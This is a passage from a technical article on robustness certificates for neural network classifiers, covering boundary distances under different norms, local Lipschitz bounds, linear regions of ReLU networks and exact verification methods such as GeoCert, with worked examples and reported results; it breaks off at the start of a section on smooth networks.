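# Lipschitz bounds and first-order robustness certificates for neural networks: when the input gradient measures robustness well

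## From input gradient to robustness radius: the linear classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "dog" or "the digit 7". Its robustness at a picture is the distance from that picture to the nearest one that it classifies differently. Two related methods estimate or bound this distance without searching for the nearest such picture. Both use the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. A first-order estimate uses the gradient at the picture itself. It takes little compute, but it can be too large or too small. A Lipschitz certificate uses an upper bound on the size of the gradient over a whole region around the picture. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The certificate guarantees a distance within which the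 class stays the same, but if the bound on the gradient is loose, that distance can be too small to be useful. This section starts with the linear classifier because its estimate, certificate and true distance are all equal.

This distance attracts interest because it is often small. Spam filter operators met the problem early, when senders reworded their messages to get past the filters. Szegedy and colleagues then found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a deep network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, as Hein and Andriushchenko recount in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and an attack is an algorithm that searches for one. When an attack succeeds, the size of the perturbation it found is an upper bound on the distance. Showing that no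 smaller perturbation exists below some size requires a lower bound, because a better attack may succeed where another has failed.

### Margins, norms and the boundary distance

Let x be the input, a vector of d numbers. d is 784 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 150,528 for ImageNet photographs at a common size. The classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the class it predicts at x and j some rival class. The margin function g is the score of c minus the score of j, so it is positive at x and zero where the two classes tie. As the input changes, the prediction stays at c as long as the margin over every rival stays positive.

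A perturbation δ is a vector added to x, and its size depends on the norm. The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the infinity-norm is the largest absolute change in any pixel, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. All three are p-norms, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with the infinity-norm as the limit for large p. The p-norm ball of radius R around x contains every input within p-norm distance R of x. With two pixels, the ball is a disc for the 2-norm, a square for the infinity-norm and a diamond for the 1-norm.

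The boundary distance is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It measures the worst case, and typical disturbances are far less harmful. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that, in the 2-norm, random noise must be larger than the boundary distance by a factor of order √d to change a linear classifier's prediction with a given small probability. Their experiments on VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, were consistent with this scaling. For d = 150,528, √d is about 388.

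One more notion connects gradients with distances. If a linear function has gradient w, a step δ changes its value by w·δ = Σwᵢδᵢ. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗ here, is the most that this change can amount to when δ has size one. If the 2-norm measures δ, the best step points straight along w and the dual norm is again the 2-norm. Under the infinity-norm every pixel may move by one unit, so the best step moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign and collects Σ|wᵢ|, the 1-norm of w. Under the 1-norm there is one unit of change to spend in total; the best step spends it all on the pixel with the largest weight and collects the infinity-norm of w. In general the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality states the same fact for steps of any size:

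|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖.

### The exact distance for a linear margin

Suppose that g(x) = w·x + b. A perturbation δ then gives

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w·δ ≥ g(x) − ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than r = g(x)/‖w‖∗, so no perturbation below that size can bring the margin to zero. It remains to find a perturbation of size r that does. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, take

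δᵢ = −r · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖∗)^(q−1).

Multiplying by wᵢ and summing gives w·δ = −r‖w‖∗ = −g(x), so the margin at x + δ is zero. Since (q−1)p = q, the p-th powers of the |δᵢ| add up to rᵖ, so δ has p-norm r. Any longer step in the same direction changes the prediction. The boundary distance of a linear margin is therefore exactly g(x)/‖w‖∗. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the same perturbation as a lemma and credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

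Franceschi and colleagues derive the formula geometrically, by inflating a ball around x until it touches the plane g = 0. The infinity-norm ball is a cube, and its first contact with the plane includes a corner, so the perturbation can change every pixel by the same amount. The 1-norm ball has its corners on the coordinate axes, so changing a single pixel suffices.

An example with two pixels illustrates all three norms. Let both pixels equal 1, and let g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. Then g(x) = 5 and w = (3, 4).

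| Norm that measures the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Boundary distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| infinity-norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 | (−5/7, −5/7) |
| 1-norm | 4 | 5/4 | (0, −5/4) |

Each of these perturbations lowers 3x₁ + 4x₂ by exactly 5. The three distances are close together with two pixels but can differ greatly with many, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated. Take 784 weights, each of absolute value 0.1, and a margin of 5. The 1-norm of w is 78.4, so a change of about 0.064 in every pixel reaches the boundary, although no single weight is large. The 2-norm distance is about 1.8, and the 1-norm distance is 50.

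With more than two classes there is one margin for each rival, and the boundary distance is the smallest of the resulting distances:

min over j ≠ c of (margin over j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖∗,

where w_c and w_j are the weight vectors of the two scores. Hein and Andriushchenko give this as the case in which their general bound is exact. The rival that attains the minimum need not be the class with the second-highest score. Add to the example a third class, over which the predicted class has a margin of only 3, with a weight difference of (0.6, 0.8). In the 2-norm that weight difference has length 1, so this boundary lies at distance 3, while the class that trails by 5 lies at distance 1.

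Pixel values usually have to stay between 0 and 1, but the formula does not include this constraint. In the two-pixel example, the 2-norm and infinity-norm perturbations end at valid images, (0.4, 0.2) and (2/7, 2/7). The 1-norm perturbation ends at (1, −0.25), which is not a valid image. The smallest valid alternative lowers the second pixel to 0, which reduces g by 4, and lowers the first pixel by 1/3, which reduces g by the remaining 1. Its size is 4/3 instead of 5/4. In other cases, no valid image lies on the boundary. If g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 and x = (0, 1), the margin is again 5 and the formula again gives a 2-norm distance of 1, yet g is at least 1 on every valid image. Ruling out perturbations cannot make the shortest remaining one any shorter, so under pixel limits the formula gives a lower bound on the distance, which is still a valid certificate but not always exact.

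Hein and Andriushchenko also compute the exact answer under limits for a linear margin in the 1-, 2- and infinity-norms, in time proportional to d log d. For the 1-norm, their algorithm sorts the pixels by weight and pushes each to its limit in turn until the margin reaches zero, as in the example. For the 2-norm, it moves all pixels in proportion to their weights and holds each one at its limit once it reaches it. They observe that earlier attacks instead clipped an illegal perturbation back into the legal range. In the example, clipping (1, −0.25) to (1, 0) leaves the margin at 1, so the prediction does not change.

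### Why the gradient norm means nothing without the margin

The distance to the boundary depends only on the ratio of the margin to the gradient norm, so a small gradient alone does not make a linear classifier robust. Multiplying every score by ten preserves their order at every input, so the predictions and boundaries do not change. In the example, the margin becomes 50 and the weight vector becomes (30, 40), with 2-norm 50. The gradient norm has grown tenfold, but the distance is still 1.

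It also has to be the gradient of the margin, and not the gradients of the separate scores. Adding the same function to all scores changes no prediction, but it can change the gradient of each score without limit. Suppose that the two scores in the example both gain a term 100x₁. Each score now has a gradient of 2-norm 100 or more, while the margin's gradient is still (3, 4). By the triangle inequality, the sum of the two score norms is a valid upper bound on the norm of the margin gradient. Using that sum here would certify a radius of about 0.025 where the true distance is 1. (A Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores likewise needs a conversion factor before it applies to a margin.)

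The loss gradient is a more common source of confusion, because training software computes it anyway. The logistic loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−g)) when the prediction is correct, and its input gradient is −w/(1 + e^g). With g = 5, the factor 1/(1 + e^5) is about 0.0067, so the loss gradient has a 2-norm of about 0.033, while the margin gradient has a 2-norm of 5. Doubling all scores reduces the loss gradient's norm to about 0.00045, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to about 10⁻²⁰. Neither change moves the decision boundary, so a network that has only become more confident looks much more robust by this measure.

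A first-order formula that divides by the loss gradient still gets the distance to the boundary wrong. The loss is about 0.007 at x and log 2, about 0.693, at the boundary, where g is zero. Extrapolating the loss linearly from x, at a slope of 0.033 per unit of distance, puts the boundary about 20.5 units away, but the true distance is 1. The scores in this example are linear, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the loss function.

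Hein and Andriushchenko rewrite the cross-entropy loss for several classes as the logarithm of one plus a sum of exponentials of negative margins, which shows that the loss depends on the scores only through the margins. Its gradient is minus a weighted sum of the margin gradients, where each weight is the probability the network assigns to the corresponding rival class. When the network is confident, all the weights are tiny, and the sum blends the directions towards several boundaries into one. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the direction is preserved. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient would then still find the boundary, until the gradient's entries become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

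### From an estimate to a certificate

A neural network's margin g is not linear, so its gradient ∇g changes from point to point. Replacing w with the gradient at x gives the first-order radius, g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖∗. This radius is the exact distance to the boundary for the linear approximation of g at x, but only an estimate for g itself.

To get a guarantee, follow the straight line from x to x + δ. The total change in g is the integral of its slopes along the way:

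g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Hölder's inequality applies at each point of the line: the slope there cannot be lower than −‖∇g(x + tδ)‖∗ ‖δ‖. Now let L(R) be the largest dual norm that the gradient takes anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. This is the local Lipschitz constant. If δ stays inside the ball, so does the whole line, and therefore

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L(R) ‖δ‖.

The margin stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than both R and g(x)/L(R). The certificate is their minimum:

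min(R, g(x)/L(R)).

The step from line to ball relies on the ball being convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the general result that the largest gradient norm on a convex domain is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant there.

The minimum includes R because L(R) bounds gradients only inside the ball, so the argument doesn't apply outside it. R can be chosen freely, but shrinking the ball to exclude steeper gradients also lowers the cap on the certificate. Since g(x)/L(R) never increases as R grows, the best R is the one that makes the two terms equal, provided L(R) varies continuously, and a binary search finds it. With several classes, the certificate is again the minimum over rival classes.

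Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, use the same inequality in reverse, fixing the attack size ε, measured in the infinity-norm, and bounding the margin of the wrong class over the right one inside that ball. The bound is the margin at x plus ε times the largest gradient norm in the ball. If this bound is negative, no attack of size ε can succeed. They contrast it with the linear approximation at x, which underlies the Fast Gradient Sign Method, an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. That attack is optimal for a linear classifier. For a small two-layer network, they show a case where the margin bends sharply close to x, so the attack ends far from the worst point in the ball.

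Let the global Lipschitz constant be the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs, and let the global certificate be g(x) divided by this constant. The global certificate is at most the best local certificate, which is at most the boundary distance. The first inequality holds because the global constant is at least L(R) for every R, so the local formula returns at least the global certificate when R is set to that value. The second holds because no input closer than the best local certificate changes the prediction.

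global certificate ≤ best local certificate ≤ boundary distance

The first-order radius can be smaller or larger than the distance to the boundary. It is never smaller than the best local certificate, because the gradient at x is one of the gradients over which L(R) takes the maximum. Two functions of a single input t, which runs from −3 to 3, show both cases. Each has a margin of 3 and a boundary at distance 1.

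| | g(t) = 4 − t² at t = 1 | g(t) = t² − 1 at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global certificate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best local certificate | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Boundary distance | 1 | 1 |
| First-order radius | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In the left-hand column, the slope steepens toward the boundary, so the estimate, extrapolated from the gentle slope at t = 1, is too large by half. In the right-hand column, the slope flattens and the estimate is too small. A user who knows only g(x) and the gradient at x cannot tell the two cases apart. When the estimate is 1.5, the boundary could be at distance 1, or even 0.01 if the function drops steeply enough just beyond x.

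Hein and Andriushchenko proved the certificate in the form above, with the minimum over rivals and the maximum over R, for classifiers whose scores have continuous derivatives. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the Lipschitz inequality |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖, which gives g(x)/L in two lines, with no integral and no R. Replacing L with the local constant L(R) over a ball of fixed radius R gives their corollary, min(R, g(x)/L(R)), which does not maximise over R. Their theorem is stated for functions with continuous derivatives, although its proof uses only the inequality.

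The second route also covers networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the scores have kinks where no gradient exists. Weng and colleagues handle the kinks with one-sided derivatives. This works because a straight line crosses only finitely many kinks, and the bound on the slope holds on each piece between them. Weng and colleagues call the earlier result a special case of theirs and remark that it implicitly assumes Lipschitz continuity. That is true, but the earlier theorem needs no extra assumption, since a function with continuous derivatives has a bounded gradient on any closed ball.

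In practice, the gaps between the terms of the ordering depend on how well one can bound the gradient. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 smooth units, Hein and Andriushchenko compared certificates from a local bound with certificates from a global one, the product of the weight norms of the two layers. On MNIST, the global certificate averaged 69% of the local one for a network trained without regularisation, and 21% for a network trained with their penalty on differences between the scores' gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share ranged from 13% to 24%. Both certificates use upper bounds on the true constants, so the percentages compare the computed bounds, not the constants themselves. Theory also predicts that the global certificate will be smaller, because a good classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, and a global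 constant has to cover the steep parts even for an input far from them. From these shallow networks, Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep ones.

Results in the same work suggest that certificates can be unreliable for comparing models. Hein and Andriushchenko tested classifiers built from Gaussian kernels (weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training images) on MNIST, and reported both the average size of the perturbation their attack needed and the average certificate. These were 1.91 and 0.058 with standard regularisation, and 3.12 and 0.045 with their own penalty. The true average distance lies between the two figures in each pair, which differ by a factor of 33 with standard regularisation and 69 with the penalty. The penalty also raised the first figure and lowered the second, so the classifier trained with it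 looks more robust when judged by the attack but less robust when judged by the certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the weak guarantees mostly to a loose bound on the gradient, which they obtained by bounding a large sum term by term.

Computing the margin g(x) takes one run of the network, and computing the gradient at x takes one more pass. Raghunathan and colleagues describe computing L(R), the maximum gradient norm over a ball, as intractable in general. But when the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, L(R) equals the gradient norm at x.

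## A ReLU network inside one linear region

Almost every input to a ReLU network has a ball around it in which the gradient is constant. At such an input, each unit is either on, because its own input is positive, or off, because its own input is negative. A linear region is a set of inputs on which every unit keeps its state. Within a linear region, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its scores are affine functions of the pixels and the exact distance formula for linear classifiers applies.

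### The affine map and its polytope

Call the number that enters a unit's ReLU its pre-activation, and let zₖ(x) be the vector of pre-activations in layer k. With weight matrices Wₖ and constants bₖ,

z₁(x) = W₁x + b₁ and zₖ(x) = Wₖ relu(zₖ₋₁(x)) + bₖ.

The last layer follows the same rule, except that no ReLU comes after it, and its entries are the class scores.

Now fix an input x and record the state of every unit. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off. At any input x′ with the same states, relu(zₖ(x′)) equals Dₖzₖ(x′). Substituting layer by layer gives

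zₖ(x′) = Vₖx′ + βₖ, with Vₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁W₁,

where β₁ = b₁ and βₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁βₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The margin over a rival class is the difference between two scores, so it is affine too, and its gradient is the difference between two rows of the last matrix V.

The states also determine where this map is valid. For hidden unit i, let vᵢ be its row of V and βᵢ its constant, and let sᵢ be +1 if the unit is on at x and −1 if it is off. The region is the set of inputs x′ that satisfy

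sᵢ(vᵢ·x′ + βᵢ) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit i.

Each inequality defines a half-space, so the region is a convex polytope with at most one facet, or flat side, per hidden unit. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) describe the region this way in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. The sides from deeper layers are flat too, even though those layers' pre-activations are only piecewise affine in the pixels. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove this by induction in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. The first layer's inequalities fix which of its units are active, so the second layer's pre-activations are affine within the region, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

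Inside the region, unit i is itself a linear classifier, with its pre-activation as the margin. The distance from x to the hyperplane on which it switches is therefore its pre-activation, taken without its sign, divided by the dual norm of its own gradient. The smallest of these distances is the facet distance d:

d = min over hidden units i of |zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖∗.

A unit whose gradient is zero cannot switch inside the region, so the minimum excludes it. Some hyperplanes may miss the polytope because other units switch first. The nearest hyperplane always meets the polytope, because the ball of radius d touches that hyperplane and lies on the correct side of every hyperplane, hence inside the polytope.

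One forward pass gives all the pre-activations, but computing their gradients by back-propagation takes a separate pass for each unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by freezing the ReLU states, which makes the network linear. They then feed it the zero image and, for each pixel, an image in which only that pixel is 1. Subtracting the response to the zero image gives the derivatives of every unit with respect to that pixel. For MNIST this takes 785 forward passes, which a GPU can run in parallel.

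### When the first-order radius is exact

The first-order radius r is the smallest value of g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖∗ over all rival classes. It is the distance from x to the nearest decision hyperplane of the region's affine map, whether or not that hyperplane passes through the region. Croce and colleagues prove that the following test is valid for every p-norm.

- If r < d, then r is the exact boundary distance.
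- If r ≥ d, then no perturbation smaller than d changes the prediction.

To prove this, take a perturbation δ smaller than both r and d. No unit switches between x and x + δ, so g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ exactly, and this is positive by Hölder's inequality. The smaller of r and d is therefore always a certificate, which proves the case r ≥ d. If r < d, the linear formula also gives a step of size r that brings the margin to zero, and the formula is still exact there because the step ends inside the region. A slightly longer step in the same direction also stays inside the region and makes the margin negative, so r is the boundary distance.

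This is the local Lipschitz certificate min(R, g(x)/L(R)) with R set to d. The gradient is constant within that radius, so L(R) is the gradient norm at x. The facet distance is needed because the gradient at x alone cannot provide a guarantee. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) also points out this limitation. When r ≥ d, however, the certificate does not depend on the margin, so for a given d, an input with r = 1000d receives the same certificate as one with r = d. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives two other lower bounds from the polyhedron around the input.

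The test can also account for limits on pixel values. Croce and colleagues replace the distance to each hyperplane with the distance to the nearest valid image on it, which raised their certificates by 20% on average. They solve this harder problem for only a few hyperplanes. The unconstrained distances are lower bounds, so the search can stop once all the remaining ones exceed the smallest constrained distance found.

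### An example with two units

Take a single input x and the margin

g(x) = 2 − relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1).

A network with one input x and two ReLU units has the margin 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1). One unit switches on at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, so the margin's slope is 0 below 0, −1 between 0 and 1, and −4 above 1. The margin reaches zero at x = 1.25, and its global Lipschitz constant is 4.

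| | x = −1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| First-order radius r | infinite | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Facet distance d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Region certificate, min(r, d) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Global Lipschitz certificate | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| Boundary distance | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

At x = 1.2 the decision boundary is nearer than the facet, so the test guarantees that the first-order estimate of 0.05 is exact. At x = 0.5 the estimate is twice the true distance, because it uses the local slope of −1 even though the slope changes to −4 before the boundary. At x = −1 both units are off, the gradient is zero, and the estimate is infinite.

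A positive output weight has the opposite effect. For the margin 2 − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − 0.5) at x = 0.25, the slope flattens from −2 to −1 at x = 0.5, so the estimate of 0.75 is less than the true distance of 1.25. When the test fails, the estimate may therefore be too large, too small or correct.

The region certificate can also be smaller than the global one. At x = 0.99, the first margin is 1.01 and the boundary is 0.26 away. The global certificate is about 0.25, but the region certificate is only 0.01, the distance to the kink. A Lipschitz bound over a larger ball covers the slopes on both sides of the kink, so its certificate can extend past it.

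The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, cannot be used to find the kink. It is zero inside a region, where the gradient is constant, and does not exist at an input where the gradient jumps. Taking the zero Hessian at x = 0.5 as proof that the margin does not bend would therefore guarantee the false radius of 1.5. Certificates based on the Hessian need smooth units for this reason. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for the input near an image at which the gradient changes most. Ordinary gradient-based search would have needed the Hessian, so they used a genetic algorithm.

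The gradient of g changes only at the boundaries between linear regions. When x crosses the facet of unit i, the gradient changes by ∇zᵢ times the derivative of g with respect to that unit's output. In the example this change is −3. At x = 0.5 the unit is off, so its zero slope removes the network's weight of −3 from the input gradient.

### How small the regions are

Lee and colleagues measured facet distances for a four-layer fully connected network trained in the ordinary way on MNIST. In the 2-norm, the median over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006 and the largest value was 0.0091. No two test images shared a region. Croce and colleagues bounded the average distance to the decision boundary between 0.34 and 0.98 for an ordinary MNIST network with one hidden layer. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the nearest facet is usually several hundred times closer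 than the decision boundary.

The exactness test therefore fails for almost all inputs to ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues applied it in the 2-norm to networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It succeeded for 0.02% of MNIST test images, 0.37% of Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 1.12% of German traffic signs. For ordinary convolutional networks, it succeeded for 0.00% of images in all three datasets.

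The first-order radius can be a good estimate even when the linear regions are small, because the gradient may change little from one region to the next. Facet distances do not measure the size of these changes. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) takes a step towards connecting the two. It defines local complexity as the average density of kinks over a dataset and proves a bound relating this density to the network's total variation, which measures how much the output changes over the input space. It presents the bound as a possible way to understand robustness, not as a certificate.

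### Enlarging the regions, and the cost

Since the facet distance has a simple formula, training can increase it directly. Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss, which they call the maximum margin regularizer:

max(0, 1 − d/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − r̄/γ_D).

Here r̄ is the signed first-order radius, which is negative when the network misclassifies the training image. The penalty falls to zero once the nearest facet is at least γ_B away and the decision hyperplane is at least γ_D away on the correct side. In practice, the facet term is an average over the nearest hyperplanes, starting with those of 10% of hidden units and narrowing to 2%, so that each update moves more than one hyperplane.

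The table compares networks with and without the penalty by the share of test images for which the first-order radius is provably exact in the 2-norm.

| Data and network | Exact, ordinary training | Test error | Exact, with penalty | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 1.59% | 0.20% | 1.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 9.61% | 11.22% | 10.22% |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 12.27% | 99.7% | 11.15% |
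| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 11.28% | 94.86% | 12.82% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 7.40% |

The 99.7% figure comes from the paper's count of 12,596 images out of 12,630; its table prints 99.97%. For fully connected networks on traffic signs, the penalty makes the estimate exact for almost all images and raises test error by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The penalty barely helps on MNIST, and for convolutional networks the estimate is exact for at most 0.09% of images on any of the three datasets.

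The penalty increases ordinary test error much more on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network and perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, it raised this error from 24.6% to 34.6% and lowered the provable upper bound on the error under attack from 100% to 61%. That bound comes from other verification methods, because the region certificate is too weak here.

The penalty helps those methods because they too have difficulty with units that might switch. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver, which represents each unit's on or off state by an integer variable, for up to two minutes on each of 1,000 MNIST images. On an ordinary convolutional network, it took almost 2,000 minutes in total and certified 1% of the images. On networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of them.

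Larger linear regions make a network easier to verify, but not necessarily more robust. To separate the two effects, Croce and colleagues compared networks trained with only the decision-boundary term to networks trained with both that term and the facet term. They computed certificates with a method by Wong and Kolter that does not stop at the first facet. For ten-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, the average certificate was 0.68 with both terms and 0.13 with the decision-boundary term alone. The average perturbation an attack needed was nearly the same, at 1.18 and 1.15. For networks with one hidden layer, attacks needed a smaller average perturbation with both terms, 0.85 against 1.30. The facet term therefore reliably improved the certificates, but there is no consistent evidence that it moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs.

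Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, can instead produce a network that resists most attacks but that verifiers can't certify. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, attacks made a convolutional network trained this way misclassify 3% of the images, but verifiers could certify none, so its error under attack was between 3% and 100%. Adding the penalty to adversarial training brought both bounds to 3.6%, while the error on unattacked images rose from 0.82% to 1.19%.

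Exact distances can also be used to measure how much larger an attack's perturbations are than necessary. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then regarded as one of the strongest, on the 12,596 traffic signs with a known boundary distance. Its perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 images and at least 20% larger for 1,145, with a maximum excess of 235%. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region method took 1,701 seconds to compute both its certificates and its exact distances.

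Lee and colleagues wanted larger regions for a different reason: gradients often serve to explain a network's predictions, and an explanation that changes with a tiny change in the image is of little use. They found the ratio |zᵢ|/‖∇zᵢ‖ hard to maximise directly. Their training method, ROLL, instead penalises each unit by

‖∇zᵢ(x)‖² + C max(0, 1 − |zᵢ(x)|).

This resembles applying the objective of a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to have a large margin, to every hidden unit. The second term fixes the scale. Without it, training could shrink a unit's gradient by reducing its incoming weights and increasing its outgoing weights, which would leave the network's output and every facet unchanged.

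At the same 98% accuracy on MNIST, ROLL raised the median facet distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092. At 97% accuracy the median reached 0.0297, about fifty times the original but still small compared with typical boundary distances. Some regions of the less accurate network were so large that they contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. In the 98% network, all test images within a region had the same label.

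Computing ROLL's gradients in full made a training step about 20 times slower. Estimating them from three randomly chosen pixels reduced the factor to about 2.3, with comparable accuracy and facet distances. On photographs with about 270,000 input values, Lee and colleagues could train with such an estimate, but computing the facet distances would have taken too much computation, so they searched for the largest change in the gradient within 8/256 per pixel of each image. ROLL lowered the median of the largest changes found by only about 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, so networks of this size may not show the large gains seen on MNIST.

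### Searching beyond the first region

When the test fails, the boundary lies in another region or on the edge of the current one, and a search can look for it. Croce and colleagues searched up to five neighbouring regions, which raised the average certificate for one MNIST network from 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.69 from Wong and Kolter's method. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) extends this search into a complete algorithm, GeoCert, which continues until it finds the exact distance to the boundary.

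GeoCert keeps a queue of facets, ordered by their distance from x, and starts with the facets of the region that contains x. At each step it removes the nearest facet. If that facet is a piece of the decision boundary, its distance is the answer. Otherwise GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's facets to the queue. Any path from x to the decision boundary must cross a facet in the queue, so the distance to the nearest one is a valid certificate whenever the user stops the search.

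In regions that do not contain x, the point on a hyperplane nearest to x may lie outside the facet, so GeoCert finds the distance to the facet by solving a small linear program for the infinity-norm or a small quadratic program for the 2-norm. The number of these programs stays manageable in each region because neighbouring regions of a ReLU network share whole faces. In an arbitrary union of polytopes, the outer boundary can break into exponentially many pieces. Jordan and colleagues prove the face-sharing property, and also that for almost all weights exactly one unit switches at each facet.

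A Lipschitz constant L speeds up the search, because the global certificate g(y)/L holds at every point y, not only at x. GeoCert can therefore order the facets by the smallest value of

‖y − x‖ + g(y)/L

over the points y on each facet. (With several rivals, it takes the smallest g(y)/L among them.) In the two-unit example at x = 0.5, both facets are 0.5 away. The facet at 1 has margin 1 and value 0.5 + 1/4 = 0.75, and the facet at 0 has margin 2 and value 0.5 + 2/4 = 1. GeoCert crosses the facet at 1, finds the boundary at distance 0.75 and never enters the region below 0. The value at x itself is the global certificate, 0.375, so the search starts from a Lipschitz certificate and improves it until it is exact.

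Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 MNIST images and two small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They compared it with a mixed-integer solver, which is also exact, and with Fast-Lip, which bounds the gradient over all regions in a ball at once.

| Hidden units | Norm | Fast-Lip certificate | Exact distance | GeoCert time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2-norm | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
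| 70 | infinity-norm | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | 2-norm | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 40 | infinity-norm | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |

Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and reached 82 to 83% of the exact distance in the 2-norm and 71% in the infinity-norm. GeoCert was slower than the solver in every case. It was also slower on the 40-unit network than on the 70-unit one, so the number of units alone does not determine its running time.

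On a network with 60 hidden units in three layers, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image. For the five images that Jordan and colleagues report, GeoCert's unfinished certificates were still the best available, 3% to 28% larger than Fast-Lip's. These networks are tiny, and Jordan and colleagues call scaling to larger ones the main open problem.

Within one region, finding the nearest point of the decision hyperplane is easy, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this problem has a single critical point. It argues that the difficulty comes from the number of relevant regions and the way the pieces of the decision boundary in them fit together. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) avoids splitting the input space into all its regions at the outset. It bounds the margin with an upper and a lower function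 and refines them where the gap between them is largest.

The same work states that the distance from x to the part of the decision boundary inside x's region is the margin divided by the 2-norm of its gradient. This holds only if the nearest point of the hyperplane lies inside the region. In the two-unit example at x = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, but the region between 0 and 1 contains no decision boundary. Passing the exactness test r < d guarantees that the nearest point lies inside the region.

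Listing all the regions is not feasible in general. *Hyperlyve* (2026) cites a proof that even counting them is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, for a network with just one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several algorithms that nevertheless enumerate them, some by moving from each region to its neighbours, as GeoCert does. *Hyperlyve* runs the enumeration in parallel and reports that treating each region separately is much faster than optimising over the whole piecewise linear function. It is designed to certify the stability of dynamical systems, so its inputs are state variables rather than image pixels.

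## Smooth networks and the error left by curvature

In a network with a smooth activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, the gradient changes gradually with the input. The network's first-order radius is rarely exact, but a bound on how fast the gradient changes also bounds the error in the radius. Let K be a number such that the gradient of g changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. If g has second derivatives, the smallest such K is the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Hessian over all inputs. All norms here are 2-norms unless stated otherwise.

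### A bracket around the boundary distance

Write g for the margin at x and G for the norm of its gradient there. By Taylor's theorem, a step δ of length s gives

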